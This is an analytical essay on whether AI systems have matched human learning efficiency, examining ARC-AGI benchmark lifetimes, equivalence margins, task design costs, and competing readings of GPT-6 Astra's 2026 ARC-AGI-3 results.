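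Showing that an AI is at least as good as people is also easier than showing that the two are equal, because it requires only the test in step 3, which rules out a deficit. If the true gap is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, ruling out a 5-point deficit takes about 220 tasks, compared with 310 for showing equality. If the AI is actually 5 points ahead, ruling out that deficit takes only about 56 tasks. This test suits Chollet's criterion because both are one-sided.

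Only a measure that can record an AI lead will show when AI overtakes humans. Uncapped move counts are therefore better than RHAE for tracking whether the gap changes sign.

Different tasks also cross zero at different times. In this invented example, positive numbers mean that the AI is ahead.

| Task | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +10 | +30 | +50 |
| B | −40 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
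| C | −70 | −50 | −30 | −10 |
| Average | −40 | −20 | 0 | +20 |

The average gap is zero in July, but the AI matches people only on task B. It is well ahead on task A and well behind on task C. In October, the AI leads by 20 points on average but still trails people on task C. The date of "human parity" would therefore depend on which tasks the average included. Whether the AI leads on average might be uncertain for weeks, but the AI could take years to pass people on the last task.

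### Who should set the margin

The choice of margin can decide whether a test finds equivalence. With a standard deviation of 30 points, an observed gap of zero on 135 games has a 90% interval of about 4 points either way. That would establish equivalence within 5 points but not within 2.

*ARC-AGI-3* sets no margin within which an AI would count as matching human efficiency. This omission is common. Singh examined 16 published claims that a shrunken model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

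Researchers who do set a margin justify it in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to compare eight top models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters usually disagree by more than that.

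Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for a particular equivalence margin can use the smallest effect that their resources allow them to detect. For ARC-AGI-3, that would be about 7.6 points with all 135 games. This method gives smaller benchmarks wider margins, so it is a poor way to decide what counts as human-level learning, though it is a reasonable way to report what a test could have found. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) is stricter about margins calculated from the results themselves. It treats them as statements about which effects the data exclude, not as evidence of equivalence, and calls a result inconclusive if the excluded effects are too large to be useful.

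For learning efficiency, variation between people offers a better basis for setting the margin. Researchers could test several new groups of adults on the same games and see how much the group averages differ. If AI differs from people by no more than two such groups usually differ from each other, that gap would be hard to call a shortfall in human-level learning. The groups would have to be large, because the averages of small groups vary more and would produce a wide margin. Differences between individuals would be far too generous a standard, since some people finish games on which others never complete a level.

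The margin should also depend on how the result will be used. A company choosing a model for routine work might accept a 5-point deficit, but a researcher claiming that AI learning is indistinguishable from human learning should need much stronger evidence.

Neither AI companies nor ARC Prize should set the margin alone. A company that wants to announce human parity benefits from a wide margin, while ARC Prize, a foundation whose purpose is to measure a remaining gap, has a reason to prefer a narrow one. An independent group could consult both and publish the margin before anyone tests the next model. It should also commit to reporting the full interval so that readers can apply a different margin.

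## Whether designers can keep finding tasks that separate humans from AI

Researchers can use statistics to compare people and AI only on tasks that somebody has made. The designers of the ARC series have made three sets of tasks that people could do and AI systems at first could not. AI systems reached high scores on each new set sooner than on the one before.

### Three versions in seven years

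The grand prize in ARC Prize's competitions has required a score of 85%, which is a convenient threshold for when a version is no longer very difficult for AI. The table shows when any AI system first approached or passed it.

| Version | Launch | Early scores of leading models | First score near or above 85% | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | December 2024 | 61 months |
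| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0% to 4% | February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.1% to 0.5% | September 2026 | 5 months |

The tasks and testing conditions differ, so these lifetimes are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on the first version only in its high-computation run, and GPT-6 Astra passed it on the third only with the Provider Adapter harness. Astra's best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, so by that measure the third version is not yet saturated.

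The 85% mark is also well above the average person's score. ARC Prize (2025), in its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, gave average human scores of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Using those averages instead would hardly change the benchmarks' lifetimes. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's cheaper run beat the human average in the same month that its expensive run passed 85%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best verified score that ARC Prize reported in December 2025 was 54%, from a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. AI therefore passed the average tester at most about two months before it came near 85%.

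Small systems have done much worse. ARC Prize's contest allows each entry only about $50 of computation and no access to commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%. Case and Danger later reached 31.53% by combining the winning neural network with a program that searches for explicit rules (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). ARC-AGI-2 therefore still separates people from AI running on a small budget.

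Scores on each version stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. On the first version, models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). o3 then reached 87.5% before the end of 2024. On the third version, Alberto reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5%. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, he remarked that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra got there only two months later, although part of that jump came from the change of harness.

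The benchmarks' lifetimes may have shrunk because AI was improving faster, and companies also had more reason to work on the puzzles once they were reporting ARC scores with their new models. The shorter lifetimes therefore don't show that tasks separating humans from AI are running out. AI scores at launch are better evidence, because they should have climbed from one version to the next if such tasks were becoming scarce. They have stayed close to zero, with a best score of about 4% on the second version and 0.5% on the third. The harness probably explains part of the low start on ARC-AGI-3, but not all of it, since Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games even after OpenAI had changed both settings.

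Three launches are a small sample, and Chollet was involved in all of them. The next launch should be more informative, because it will be the first to test a model that has already matched people at learning unfamiliar games. An opening score of 2% would suggest that designers can still find plenty of tasks that separate humans from AI, while 40% would suggest that they are having trouble.

### The price of a new version

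People took about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second. The second figure is an average that a few slow solvers may have raised, since Case and Danger cite a median attempt of 2.3 minutes. For the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* reports a median of 8.1 minutes for a successful attempt at a whole game. A game has six to ten levels, so each level takes roughly 50 to 80 seconds, which is no longer than a puzzle from the second version.

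The designers' work grew much more than the solvers' did. Greg Kamradt told Push to Talk that a game began as a half-page description that everyone on the team could criticise. The developer built a version for colleagues to play, and then ARC Prize gave it to outside testers. If the testers couldn't beat it, the developer had to rework it. The team started with Unity, a commercial game engine, found it too slow and wrote its own. Kamradt said hiring, motivating and sometimes firing developers took much more effort than he expected.

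Each version also has to resist the methods that worked on earlier ones. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that entrants had solved in the 2020 contest, because programs could find the answers by trying huge numbers of combinations. ARC Prize later acknowledged that random search could beat some of the games in the preview of ARC-AGI-3. For the full version, the foundation ran automated players that made up to a million random moves, and required that they fail every level after the tutorial. It also compared the games' solution programs to check that no two games were too alike.

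ARC Prize hasn't published the total cost of *ARC-AGI-3*, but it promised on its preview page that every donation above $5,000 would pay for one new game. At that rate, the benchmark's 135 games would have cost roughly $675,000. The true figure may be quite different, because $5,000 is a fundraising number and the foundation tested 414 candidates to get those games.

Paying everyone who tested the candidates cost less than a quarter as much as Astra's 12 runs on the semi-private games, which cost about $359,000 in total. Attendance fees of $115 to $140 for 486 people come to between $56,000 and $68,000, and the $5 bonuses added at most about $14,000.

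A shortage of ideas for new games may limit designers more than money does. The preview page lists inventing new games among the main difficulties and includes a request for ideas from the public. Developers can write code faster with AI tools and a foundation can raise more money, but neither guarantees an idea for a game that is unlike existing ones, easy for people to learn and hard for the latest models.

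### Building time and solving time

Work on the second version began in 2022, before ARC Prize existed, and took more than two years. It was released in March 2025 and lasted 11 months. Work on the third version began in early 2025 and took a little over a year, and that version lasted five months.

Suppose designers began each new version of ARC only after AI had beaten the last one, and each version took 14 months to build and five months to beat. An unsolved version would then exist for five of every 19 months, or about a quarter of the time. During the other 14 months, AI could still be worse than people at learning many kinds of tasks, but no ARC benchmark would show it.

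ARC Prize has avoided most of this delay by overlapping its projects. The second version launched only three months after o3's result, and the third launched about one month after the first score near 85% on the second. TBPN Digest (2026) reported at the March launch that the foundation had already started on a fourth version and planned a fifth. It intended to release one a year for the next two years if AI progress justified it, without committing to fixed dates. A yearly schedule would put the fourth version in about March 2027, half a year after Astra's results. The foundation would need about three teams with staggered deadlines to always have an unsolved version available at the pace of the third one.

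The disadvantage of overlapping work on successive versions is that designers have to guess what AI will still be unable to do when they finish. The designers of the second version could study existing reasoning models, and found that they had trouble when a symbol stood for something, when several rules interacted, and when a rule changed with the context. Work on the fourth version began while the best models scored below 1% on the third, so its early plans can't have accounted for how Astra plays.

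Such guesses have been poor so far. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer on ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that he expected only a system built on a completely new paradigm to saturate it. He didn't think a big AI lab would manage it with money and computation, though he stressed that this was his personal view. Five months after the benchmark launched, OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9%, but nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about the model to judge whether it counts as a new paradigm.

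### Whether the tasks are still easy for people

Designers could always produce a test that AI fails if they didn't care whether people passed it. Unless ordinary people still find the tasks easy, a series of new benchmark versions isn't evidence that designers can keep finding tasks that separate humans from AI.

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 as harder for AI than ARC-AGI-1 but about as easy for people. Average human scores of 64.2% on the first version and 60% on the second seem to support this, though the first group worked online and the second attended supervised sessions. However, the second version clearly takes people more effort. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes the designers' remark that testers could often solve puzzles in the first version almost instantly, without much thought. The average tester also scored far below the 95% that Chollet had predicted a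 smart person would get on the second version, although he may not have had the average tester in mind.

People finished 42% of their recorded attempts at the public games of the third version. This doesn't prove that the ideas have become harder, because a game is longer than a puzzle and a player who can't solve one level can't finish it. But it is difficult to call the games easy when people didn't finish most of their attempts.

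In the second and third versions, a task qualified as "easy" if at least two out of nine or ten people solved it, which is a weak standard. ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games show that the choice of threshold matters a lot.

| Share of testers who must finish | Public games that qualify |
|---|---|
| At least two people | 25 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 60% | 6 |
| 80% | 1 |

The only game in the last row is r11l, which all ten testers finished. A stricter designer could use individual levels as tasks, and many of the early levels would probably pass an 80% threshold.

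The designers' original aims were closer to the ordinary meaning of "easy". On their preview page, they asked for games that a person could pick up in under a minute and finish in five to ten minutes. The median successful attempt falls within that range. ARC Prize reported that most people beat the preview games, but this was no longer true of most games in the public set.

If the share of people who pass keeps falling from one version to the next, designers could run out of tasks that are easy for people but keep releasing new ARC benchmarks. ARC Prize could detect this by reporting, for every version, the share of tasks that at least eight of ten people complete and the AI scores on just those tasks. A score near 100% on them would mean that almost all of the AI's remaining failures were on tasks that many people also fail.

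### What the fourth version might test

ARC Prize has published little about ARC-AGI-4. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation, but say it had no official release material when they wrote. After Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was exploring tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, but did not promise that the next version would test either.

Either subject would depart from ARC Prize's stated aim. In January 2025, ARC Prize wrote that it was not trying to measure AI with "superhuman exam questions", and that future versions of its benchmark would work on the gap in basic human capability. A test of the ability to improve AI systems would also need experts for its baseline.

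NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test in which P-Zero Research gave AI systems eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data, and compared their results with those of 24 experts from companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The comparison is rough because there were only eight tasks, some with as few as two experts. The test also covers designing experiments and reading the results, but not choosing which problem to study. Still, the result suggests that using experts instead of ordinary people as the human baseline would not necessarily bring the gap back. AI may already be ahead on parts of AI research but still behind on some everyday kind of learning that nobody has tested.

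Open-ended innovation fits the original aim more easily, because ordinary people do invent things. A designer could give each player a box of simulated parts and 20 minutes to build as many different working machines as possible. Most people could build something, and there would be no maximum score to reach.

Scoring would be much harder than in the existing games, where the software detects a win. Someone would have to decide whether two machines are really different, and whether a clever one is worth more than five dull ones. A language model acting as judge might favour the kind of invention that language models produce. Human judges would be slower and would disagree with one another. The result would also depend on speed, since an AI system could build thousands of machines in the time a person takes to build three. To keep the comparison about learning, a designer would have to limit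 the number of parts or moves instead of the time.

### Looking outside grids and games

ARC-AGI covers a small part of what ordinary people can learn. In April 2026, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-3 the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence it knew of. ARC Prize was judging its own benchmark, but if it was right, Astra has saturated the last benchmark of that kind, at least under the more favourable harness.

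Other games with hidden rules have not provided a lasting alternative. Astra won nearly all of DiG-bench's public text games within weeks of the benchmark's release. The clearest weakness that Guanghan Ning's puzzles exposed was Opus 5's in a single game, and Astra has since overtaken Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

The preview page for ARC-AGI-3 suggested some less explored features, such as making the player work out what another character knows or find a way around other agents. Designers can add these to a grid game fairly easily, but moving further from that format brings different problems.

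People get better at an instrument or a new job by practicing over weeks. A benchmark could teach an invented skill in 20 one-hour sessions and measure how quickly each learner improves. At the rate ARC Prize paid, about $77 an hour, each person would cost around $1,500. Testing ten people on each of 55 tasks would cost about $840,000, roughly ten times the total paid to testers for ARC-AGI-3. Many people would also drop out. In the testing for ARC-AGI-2, only 70% of those who registered attended even one session.

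Most adults can learn physical tasks such as folding an unfamiliar garment or opening an awkward latch after a few tries. An AI system needs a robot to take the same test, and even if it learns quickly, it can fail because the robot's hand is clumsy. Designers could have people control the same robot remotely, so that both use the same hand. People would then have to learn the controls as well as the task, which might remove much of their advantage.

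Computer-use tasks built on ordinary office programs are a poor test of learning, because models have been trained on the programs' manuals and people have used the programs for years. Designers would have to invent software with unfamiliar rules. That software would be close to an ARC-AGI-3 game with text labels, so a model that had mastered the games might do well on it too.

Designers could test how quickly humans and AI systems learn to deal with people. Someone who joins a new team, for example, soon learns whom to ask for what. Real colleagues behave differently each time, so a fair test would need many repetitions. Simulated colleagues would probably be language models, which an AI system might find easier to predict than a person would.

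These difficulties explain why designers prefer short games on a screen, but they don't show that AI has caught up with humans in the other areas. The gap between humans and AI could last longest in the areas where tests cost the most to build.

### Searching against the model

Designers can find these tasks more efficiently by testing drafts on an AI system. In adversarial task collection, a person writes a task, tests it on a model, and revises it until the model fails. Other people then attempt the task to confirm that it is sound and easy for humans. ARC Prize did something like this for the second version of its benchmark, presenting example puzzles that at least two people had solved but no leading reasoning system had.

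Designers who keep only the puzzles a model fails risk including some that it failed by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate puzzles. It will fail about 100 of them in a single run. The model's score on a benchmark made of those 100 would be 0% for that run, but it would solve about 90 of them on a second run. Keeping only the puzzles that the model fails three times in a row would leave about one. Designers therefore need to run the model repeatedly, and they should take the final score from a run that wasn't used to choose the tasks.

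Adversarial collection also ties the benchmark to one model. A different model might solve the same tasks easily, and a newer version may no longer have the weakness that the writers found. This matters less if the benchmark is only meant to show that the original model still falls short somewhere.

AI systems could write the tasks too. A model could invent a puzzle it is unable to solve, because the writer already knows the hidden rule that a solver has to find. For example, it could write a game with an odd rule and then, in a fresh session with no memory of writing it, fail to work the rule out. ARC Prize has so far relied on people for this, and its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasises that human designers made each game by hand.

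An automated search might run as follows:

1. A model writes a large number of small games.
2. Software discards those that random play can beat or that resemble earlier games.
3. Ten people try each remaining game, and the designers drop those that few of them finish.
4. The strongest available model plays the games that people found easy, several times each.
5. Designers examine the games that the model keeps failing, to make sure the fault isn't in the game.

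Testing candidate games on people before running the model may be cheaper than the reverse. By ARC Prize's figures, ten human attempts at a game cost about $128, while running Astra on one game at maximum effort cost about $315. If a third of 1,000 candidates pass the human test, the human testing costs $128,000 and a single run of Astra on the remaining games costs about $105,000, for a total of about $233,000. Running Astra on all 1,000 first would cost $315,000. A cheaper model could reduce the cost further, because designers can immediately discard any game it solves.

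Games that are easy for people but too hard for Astra cost more to find as they become rarer. If one candidate in 1,000 qualifies, each such game costs about $233,000 to find, and a set of 55 would cost nearly $13 million. At one in 20, the same set would cost about $260,000. The cost of finding the next such game could therefore be used to measure how scarce these games are, and it would keep rising after benchmark scores had reached 100%.

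A search through generated tasks can find only the kinds of tasks its generator can produce. A program that makes grid games will never produce a test of bicycle riding, however many games it makes. Companies could also train their models on the output of similar generators, which would narrow the measured gap just as practice on lookalike puzzles does.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Some researchers have stopped looking for tasks that people find easy and instead use problems that no one has solved. These problems are in enormous supply, have no answer key to leak, and don't cap scores at human level. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the proof, so no panel of judges is needed.

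AI systems have had some success with such problems. *ARC-AGI-3* cites an example that the physicist Steve Hsu published in late 2025, in which an AI system found a new result in quantum physics. In July 2026, Alberto wrote that the newest models could now do things like refute a conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model he was writing about, GPT-5.6 Sol, still did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

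Open problems can't replace tasks that people find easy, because they don't provide a human rate of learning to compare with the AI's. An AI system that fails to prove a famous conjecture has done no worse than the mathematicians who tried, so its failure isn't evidence of a gap. If it succeeds, it has gone beyond people on that problem, but it may have used knowledge and computation that no person has, and it might still be slow to learn a simple game.

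Success rates are also hard to interpret. A company might try its model on 10,000 open problems and announce only the 20 it solved, and few mathematicians might ever have attempted those 20. A fair comparison would need the full list of attempts and an estimate of how much effort people had already put into each problem.

Open problems are better suited to comparing AI systems with one another after easier tests have saturated, but each problem can be used only once. After the first solution appears, later models may have been trained on it, so the same proof from a second system is much weaker evidence of ability.

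## Whether the closing point can be recognised

In September 2026, people first had a serious reason to ask whether AI had caught up with human learners. OpenAI, ARC Prize and outside critics drew different conclusions from the same GPT-6 Astra scores.

### How people read Astra's scores

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, citing the 99.9% score. It said in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real-world use and did not specifically target the benchmark. The announcement's remark about "human parity on the benchmark" came from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize.

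OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his guess that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026) reports that he added that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, so the post also advertised Nvidia's products.

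ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and said that Astra had surpassed human parity in action efficiency and cleared the bar set by ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched in March, ARC Prize (2026) had described the gap it wanted to show as one between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. It did not claim AGI, because it had said from the start that saturation would not prove it and because the games are much simpler than the real world. Before the result, Chollet had told Fast Company that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported in April.

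The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, responded on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the ARC result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI. He was pleased that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, because he had argued for years that AI needed to do this. He thought the key unknown was how robust that ability is. He expected Astra to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how Astra works and had given early access to enthusiasts but not sceptics.

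Marcus and ARC Prize both accept that Astra made a real advance, and doubt that closed games can establish general intelligence. Marcus's complaints about secrecy are good reasons to withhold judgement, but they aren't evidence that Astra learns less well than people. In these posts, neither he nor ARC Prize named a task that ordinary people learn easily but Astra, with its memory intact, does not. Marcus called his view "VERY tentative".

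### Four possible criteria

People could settle such disagreements more easily if they chose a criterion before seeing the scores. There are at least four candidates.

| Criterion | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Designers search for a discriminating task with a stated effort and find none | A record of every candidate task, its author, and the results of people and AI over repeated runs |
| AI does as well as people on a new set of tasks under a preregistered plan, one published before the test | Unseen tasks, a new group of human testers, and a margin, harness and effort setting chosen in advance |
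| New benchmarks saturate faster than designers can build them | The dates on which work began, the benchmark launched and AI saturated it, for many benchmarks that people find easy |
| AI matches a fixed profile of human abilities, or a forecasting question resolves | A list of conditions, a human standard for each, and a rule for combining them |

### A search that finds nothing

Chollet's criterion becomes usable once someone states how much searching is enough. A group of designers could commit to testing 2,000 candidate tasks from 20 independent teams, with half of them outside screen games. If the AI reliably passed every task that at least eight of ten people completed, the search would have failed to find a task that is easy for people but hard for the AI.

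This could lead to announcing parity too early if all 20 teams overlooked the same kind of task, or left out skills that take weeks to learn because they cost too much to test. It could also delay the announcement, because a few of the 2,000 tasks will probably have faults that affect only the AI, such as a harness that doesn't pass on an important detail. Any one of these faults would look like a remaining gap and block the announcement until someone found it.

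ARC Prize has not reported a search of this kind for Astra. Its last large search for new games ended before Astra existed, so there is no current result for this criterion.

One inexpensive place to start would be questions whose right answer is "I don't know". Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, was 51%, down from 92%. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the best overall score on a newer version of that test was 54, on a scale from −100 to +100. Most people can say that they have never heard of something, so they might do better than AI at admitting ignorance. However, these figures have no human baseline, and an AI's weakness at admitting ignorance might have little to do with learning.

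### A test with its rules fixed in advance

Astra's results nearly met the second criterion, but only under the favourable harness. The test also lacked most of the necessary safeguards. ARC Prize set no margin and tested 12 combinations of harness and effort. The games were not new either, since ARC Prize had been testing commercial models on the semi-private set for months.

The way the score was reported shows why the plan has to come first. According to The Next Web, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. The published announcement gave 99.9%, from the "high" setting, in line with OpenAI's policy of reporting the best score at any effort. The two scores differ by only 1.3 points, but with a margin of 1 point below the full score, 98.6% would fail and 99.9% would pass. The harness matters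 far more, since the best Standard score fell about 37 points short.

Such a test could indicate parity too early if its new tasks resembled those in the AI's training, or if a good average hid one bad failure. It could also detect parity late if the harness discarded information that people naturally remember. An AI that outperformed people could even fail a test for strict equivalence, so the plan should be to test only whether the AI is at least as good as people.

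The test is hard to repeat because its tasks must be kept secret. Testing a commercial model reveals the tasks to its developer, so a set of tasks is completely new only the first time it is used. An evaluator could test all the leading models within a few days and then retire the set.

Ruling out a difference of 5 points in either direction takes about 310 tasks under the assumptions used earlier. At ARC Prize's prices, ten human attempts at each of 310 games would cost about $40,000, and one run of Astra at maximum effort would cost about $98,000. Making the games would cost around $1.6 million, based on the foundation's fundraising figure of $5,000 per game. An AI company could afford that, but it is a lot for a small foundation.

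On new games of the same kind, Astra would probably pass with the Provider Adapter and fail with the Standard harness. Nobody knows how it would do on very different tasks.

### Benchmarks that don't last

The third criterion has already produced a false positive. By February 2026, AI systems had come close to 85% on ARC-AGI-2, in less than half the time the benchmark took to build. A month later, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and the harness explains only part of the difference in scores.

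ARC-AGI-3 also meets the criterion if Provider Adapter scores count. This suggests that AI is improving quickly and that careful human testing is slow. Doubling the number of designers might shorten the building time enough to reverse the result, even with no change in AI capabilities.

The result also depends on what counts as a new benchmark. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a harder version of its Intelligence Index the day after it published Astra's results. By November, Tom's Hardware was citing version 5, on which the top model scored 59. An index made mostly of existing tests can be revised quickly, while a set of human-tested games takes a year to build, so the criterion could be met for one kind of benchmark and not the other.

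Difficult problems can indefinitely delay the announcement that the gap has closed. Pixel Magazine describes a new Epoch AI benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems, two of which Astra solved with computer-checked proofs. AI may take years to saturate that benchmark, but people haven't solved the problems either, so the criterion makes sense only for tasks that ordinary people still find easy.

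### A fixed profile

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as an AI system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems in ten broad areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on psychologists' classification of human abilities. Each area counts for 10% of the total, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

When a profile is fixed, nobody can add a condition after an AI meets the old ones. People could still declare parity too early if they focus on the total score. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90%, even though it might be unable to remember anything it learned the day before. A profile can also omit an ability that nobody thought of.

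Parity may be recognised too late if the test for it demands more than ordinary learning. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but a system could learn as efficiently as people without having mastered most jobs. EconoTimes noted in late October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, which left open whether Astra meets that definition. On a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, Astra scored about 80 Elo points below Sol, according to Pixel Magazine. On the usual Elo scale, this means judges would prefer Sol's work in about 61% of comparisons. The economic measure therefore fell while scores on learning games rose sharply.

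Marcus uses a list of ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. On 3 September, he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Three days later, Diario TI reports, he thought Astra might be able to do one or two. By that list, AI is still far from general intelligence, but the estimate is Marcus's own, and he is a party to the bet.

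A forecasting question has the same strengths and weaknesses as a profile, and its answer depends on its wording. Suppose a question had asked whether any AI would score 85% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Astra's score would have resolved it as "yes" in September if the rules accepted the Provider Adapter, but not if they required the Standard harness. A question written in March might not have specified which of the two counted.

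### The weakness that was supposed to last

ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. This is still true of systems that rely on brute force, but not of leading models.

ARC Prize's expectation was reasonable in March. The leading models scored below 1%, so there was little evidence of how they would play once they understood a game. Some systems that had got further were extremely inefficient, such as the preview entry that used about 109,000 actions to complete 13 levels.

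An earlier prediction was that AI would keep wasting moves even after it learned to work out the rules. Astra overcame both weaknesses together, probably because most wasted moves come from not knowing the rules. An AI system can therefore have fewer obstacles left than a list of its current failures suggests.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because one weakness can hide another. They can't test how well a system remembers a game after a week if it never learns the game. The last discriminating task may depend on an ability that nobody can test until AI has overcome a more basic problem, so ranking today's weaknesses by how hard they seem to fix is a poor way to predict which will last longest.

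ARC Prize's prediction may be partly right, because the evidence against it comes from the Provider Adapter. Astra may still waste many moves when it has to rely on its own notes.

ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, and Marcus expects open-ended tasks to cause Astra trouble. They may be right, but they have published little evidence of how Astra handles such tasks. Anyone making such a prediction should write down beforehand what result would show it was wrong, as ARC Prize in effect did by measuring moves.

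### Chollet's changing forecast

In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new to it. He said this would put the model "on the path" to AGI, not that the model would have reached it. That December, he wrote, as quoted by Willison, that OpenAI's o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked, and that everyone's intuitions about AI needed updating.

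In March 2026, Chollet discussed his forecast on the podcast Lightcone (2026), in an episode with a chapter called "AGI by 2030?". Summify's *François Chollet*, an AI-generated summary of the interview, reports that he expected AGI around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. It gives the date as "by 2030" in one place and "as early as 2030" in another, and the second wording would allow for AGI arriving several years later.

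The version numbers fit a date around 2030. If ARC Prize released one version a year after March 2026, the sixth would appear in March 2029 and the seventh in March 2030. Chollet evidently expected the foundation to find tasks that distinguish humans from AI for at least two versions after the third.

After Astra's results, he brought his forecast forward. Pixel Magazine, relaying a report by The Decoder, quotes him as saying that progress was "twice as fast" as he had predicted. The article gives no new date. "Twice as fast" could mean, for example, that the four years from March 2026 to March 2030 shrink to two, in which case AGI would arrive in about March 2028. A yearly schedule would have reached only ARC-AGI-5 by then. However, one large jump doesn't show that progress will continue at that rate.

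Chollet's revision deserves some weight because he had reasons to be cautious. His company is developing an alternative to deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and he has long argued that such models are an inefficient route to AGI. But he changed his forecast a lot because of one model's results, so he could easily change it again.

### A date or a period

In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize claimed that its first benchmark had pinpointed the "exact moment" in late 2024 when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. ARC Prize could give an exact date only for the test of o3. The version that OpenAI released four months later scored much lower, so even that date depends on which o3 is meant. Companies also release models months apart, so a benchmark can show only that a threshold was crossed somewhere between two releases.

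The same release can look like a turning point on one measure and a minor update on another. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. On the Artificial Analysis index that OpenAI published at Astra's launch, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

The date the gap closes also depends on which resource is measured. Astra passed the human baseline for moves in September, but it still cost more per game than people did and had probably needed thousands of times as much training data. The gaps in cost and data could close in different years, or never. The gap may also have closed on short games years before it closes on skills that people practise for months.

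Even the date for moves is uncertain. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 using a harness Nvidia built, but doesn't say whether the games were public or semi-private, or how many moves Opus 5 used. If the result holds on unseen games, a model from July could already learn them all, and OpenAI's choice of harness only made this ability obvious in September.

The gap is therefore better described as closing over a period than on a single date. Researchers could date the start of the period to the first kind of task on which AI learned as efficiently as people. The end could be dated provisionally to the first model for which nobody had found a task that people learned more efficiently. Astra is evidence that the period has begun for moves in short games, but there is no comparable evidence that it has ended.

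Later tests will help narrow down when the gap closed. In 2030, designers could test Astra on tasks invented after its training, which it couldn't have practised. If people learned one of these tasks easily and Astra didn't, the gap was still open in 2026. Finding no such task would make designers more confident that the gap had closed by then, though a later task could still overturn that conclusion. They would have to use the 2026 harnesses as well as newer ones, because better software might let Astra do things it couldn't do at release.

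Brockman's suggestion that people will look back on this time as the creation of AGI is a different kind of retrospective judgement. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) treats it as a historical claim and compares it to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked many of today's features. Historians may well choose 2026 because of what people did with Astra, even if it turns out to have learned some things much more slowly than a child. Researchers would need access to the model itself to measure its learning, so OpenAI would have to keep Astra available to them long after sales ended.
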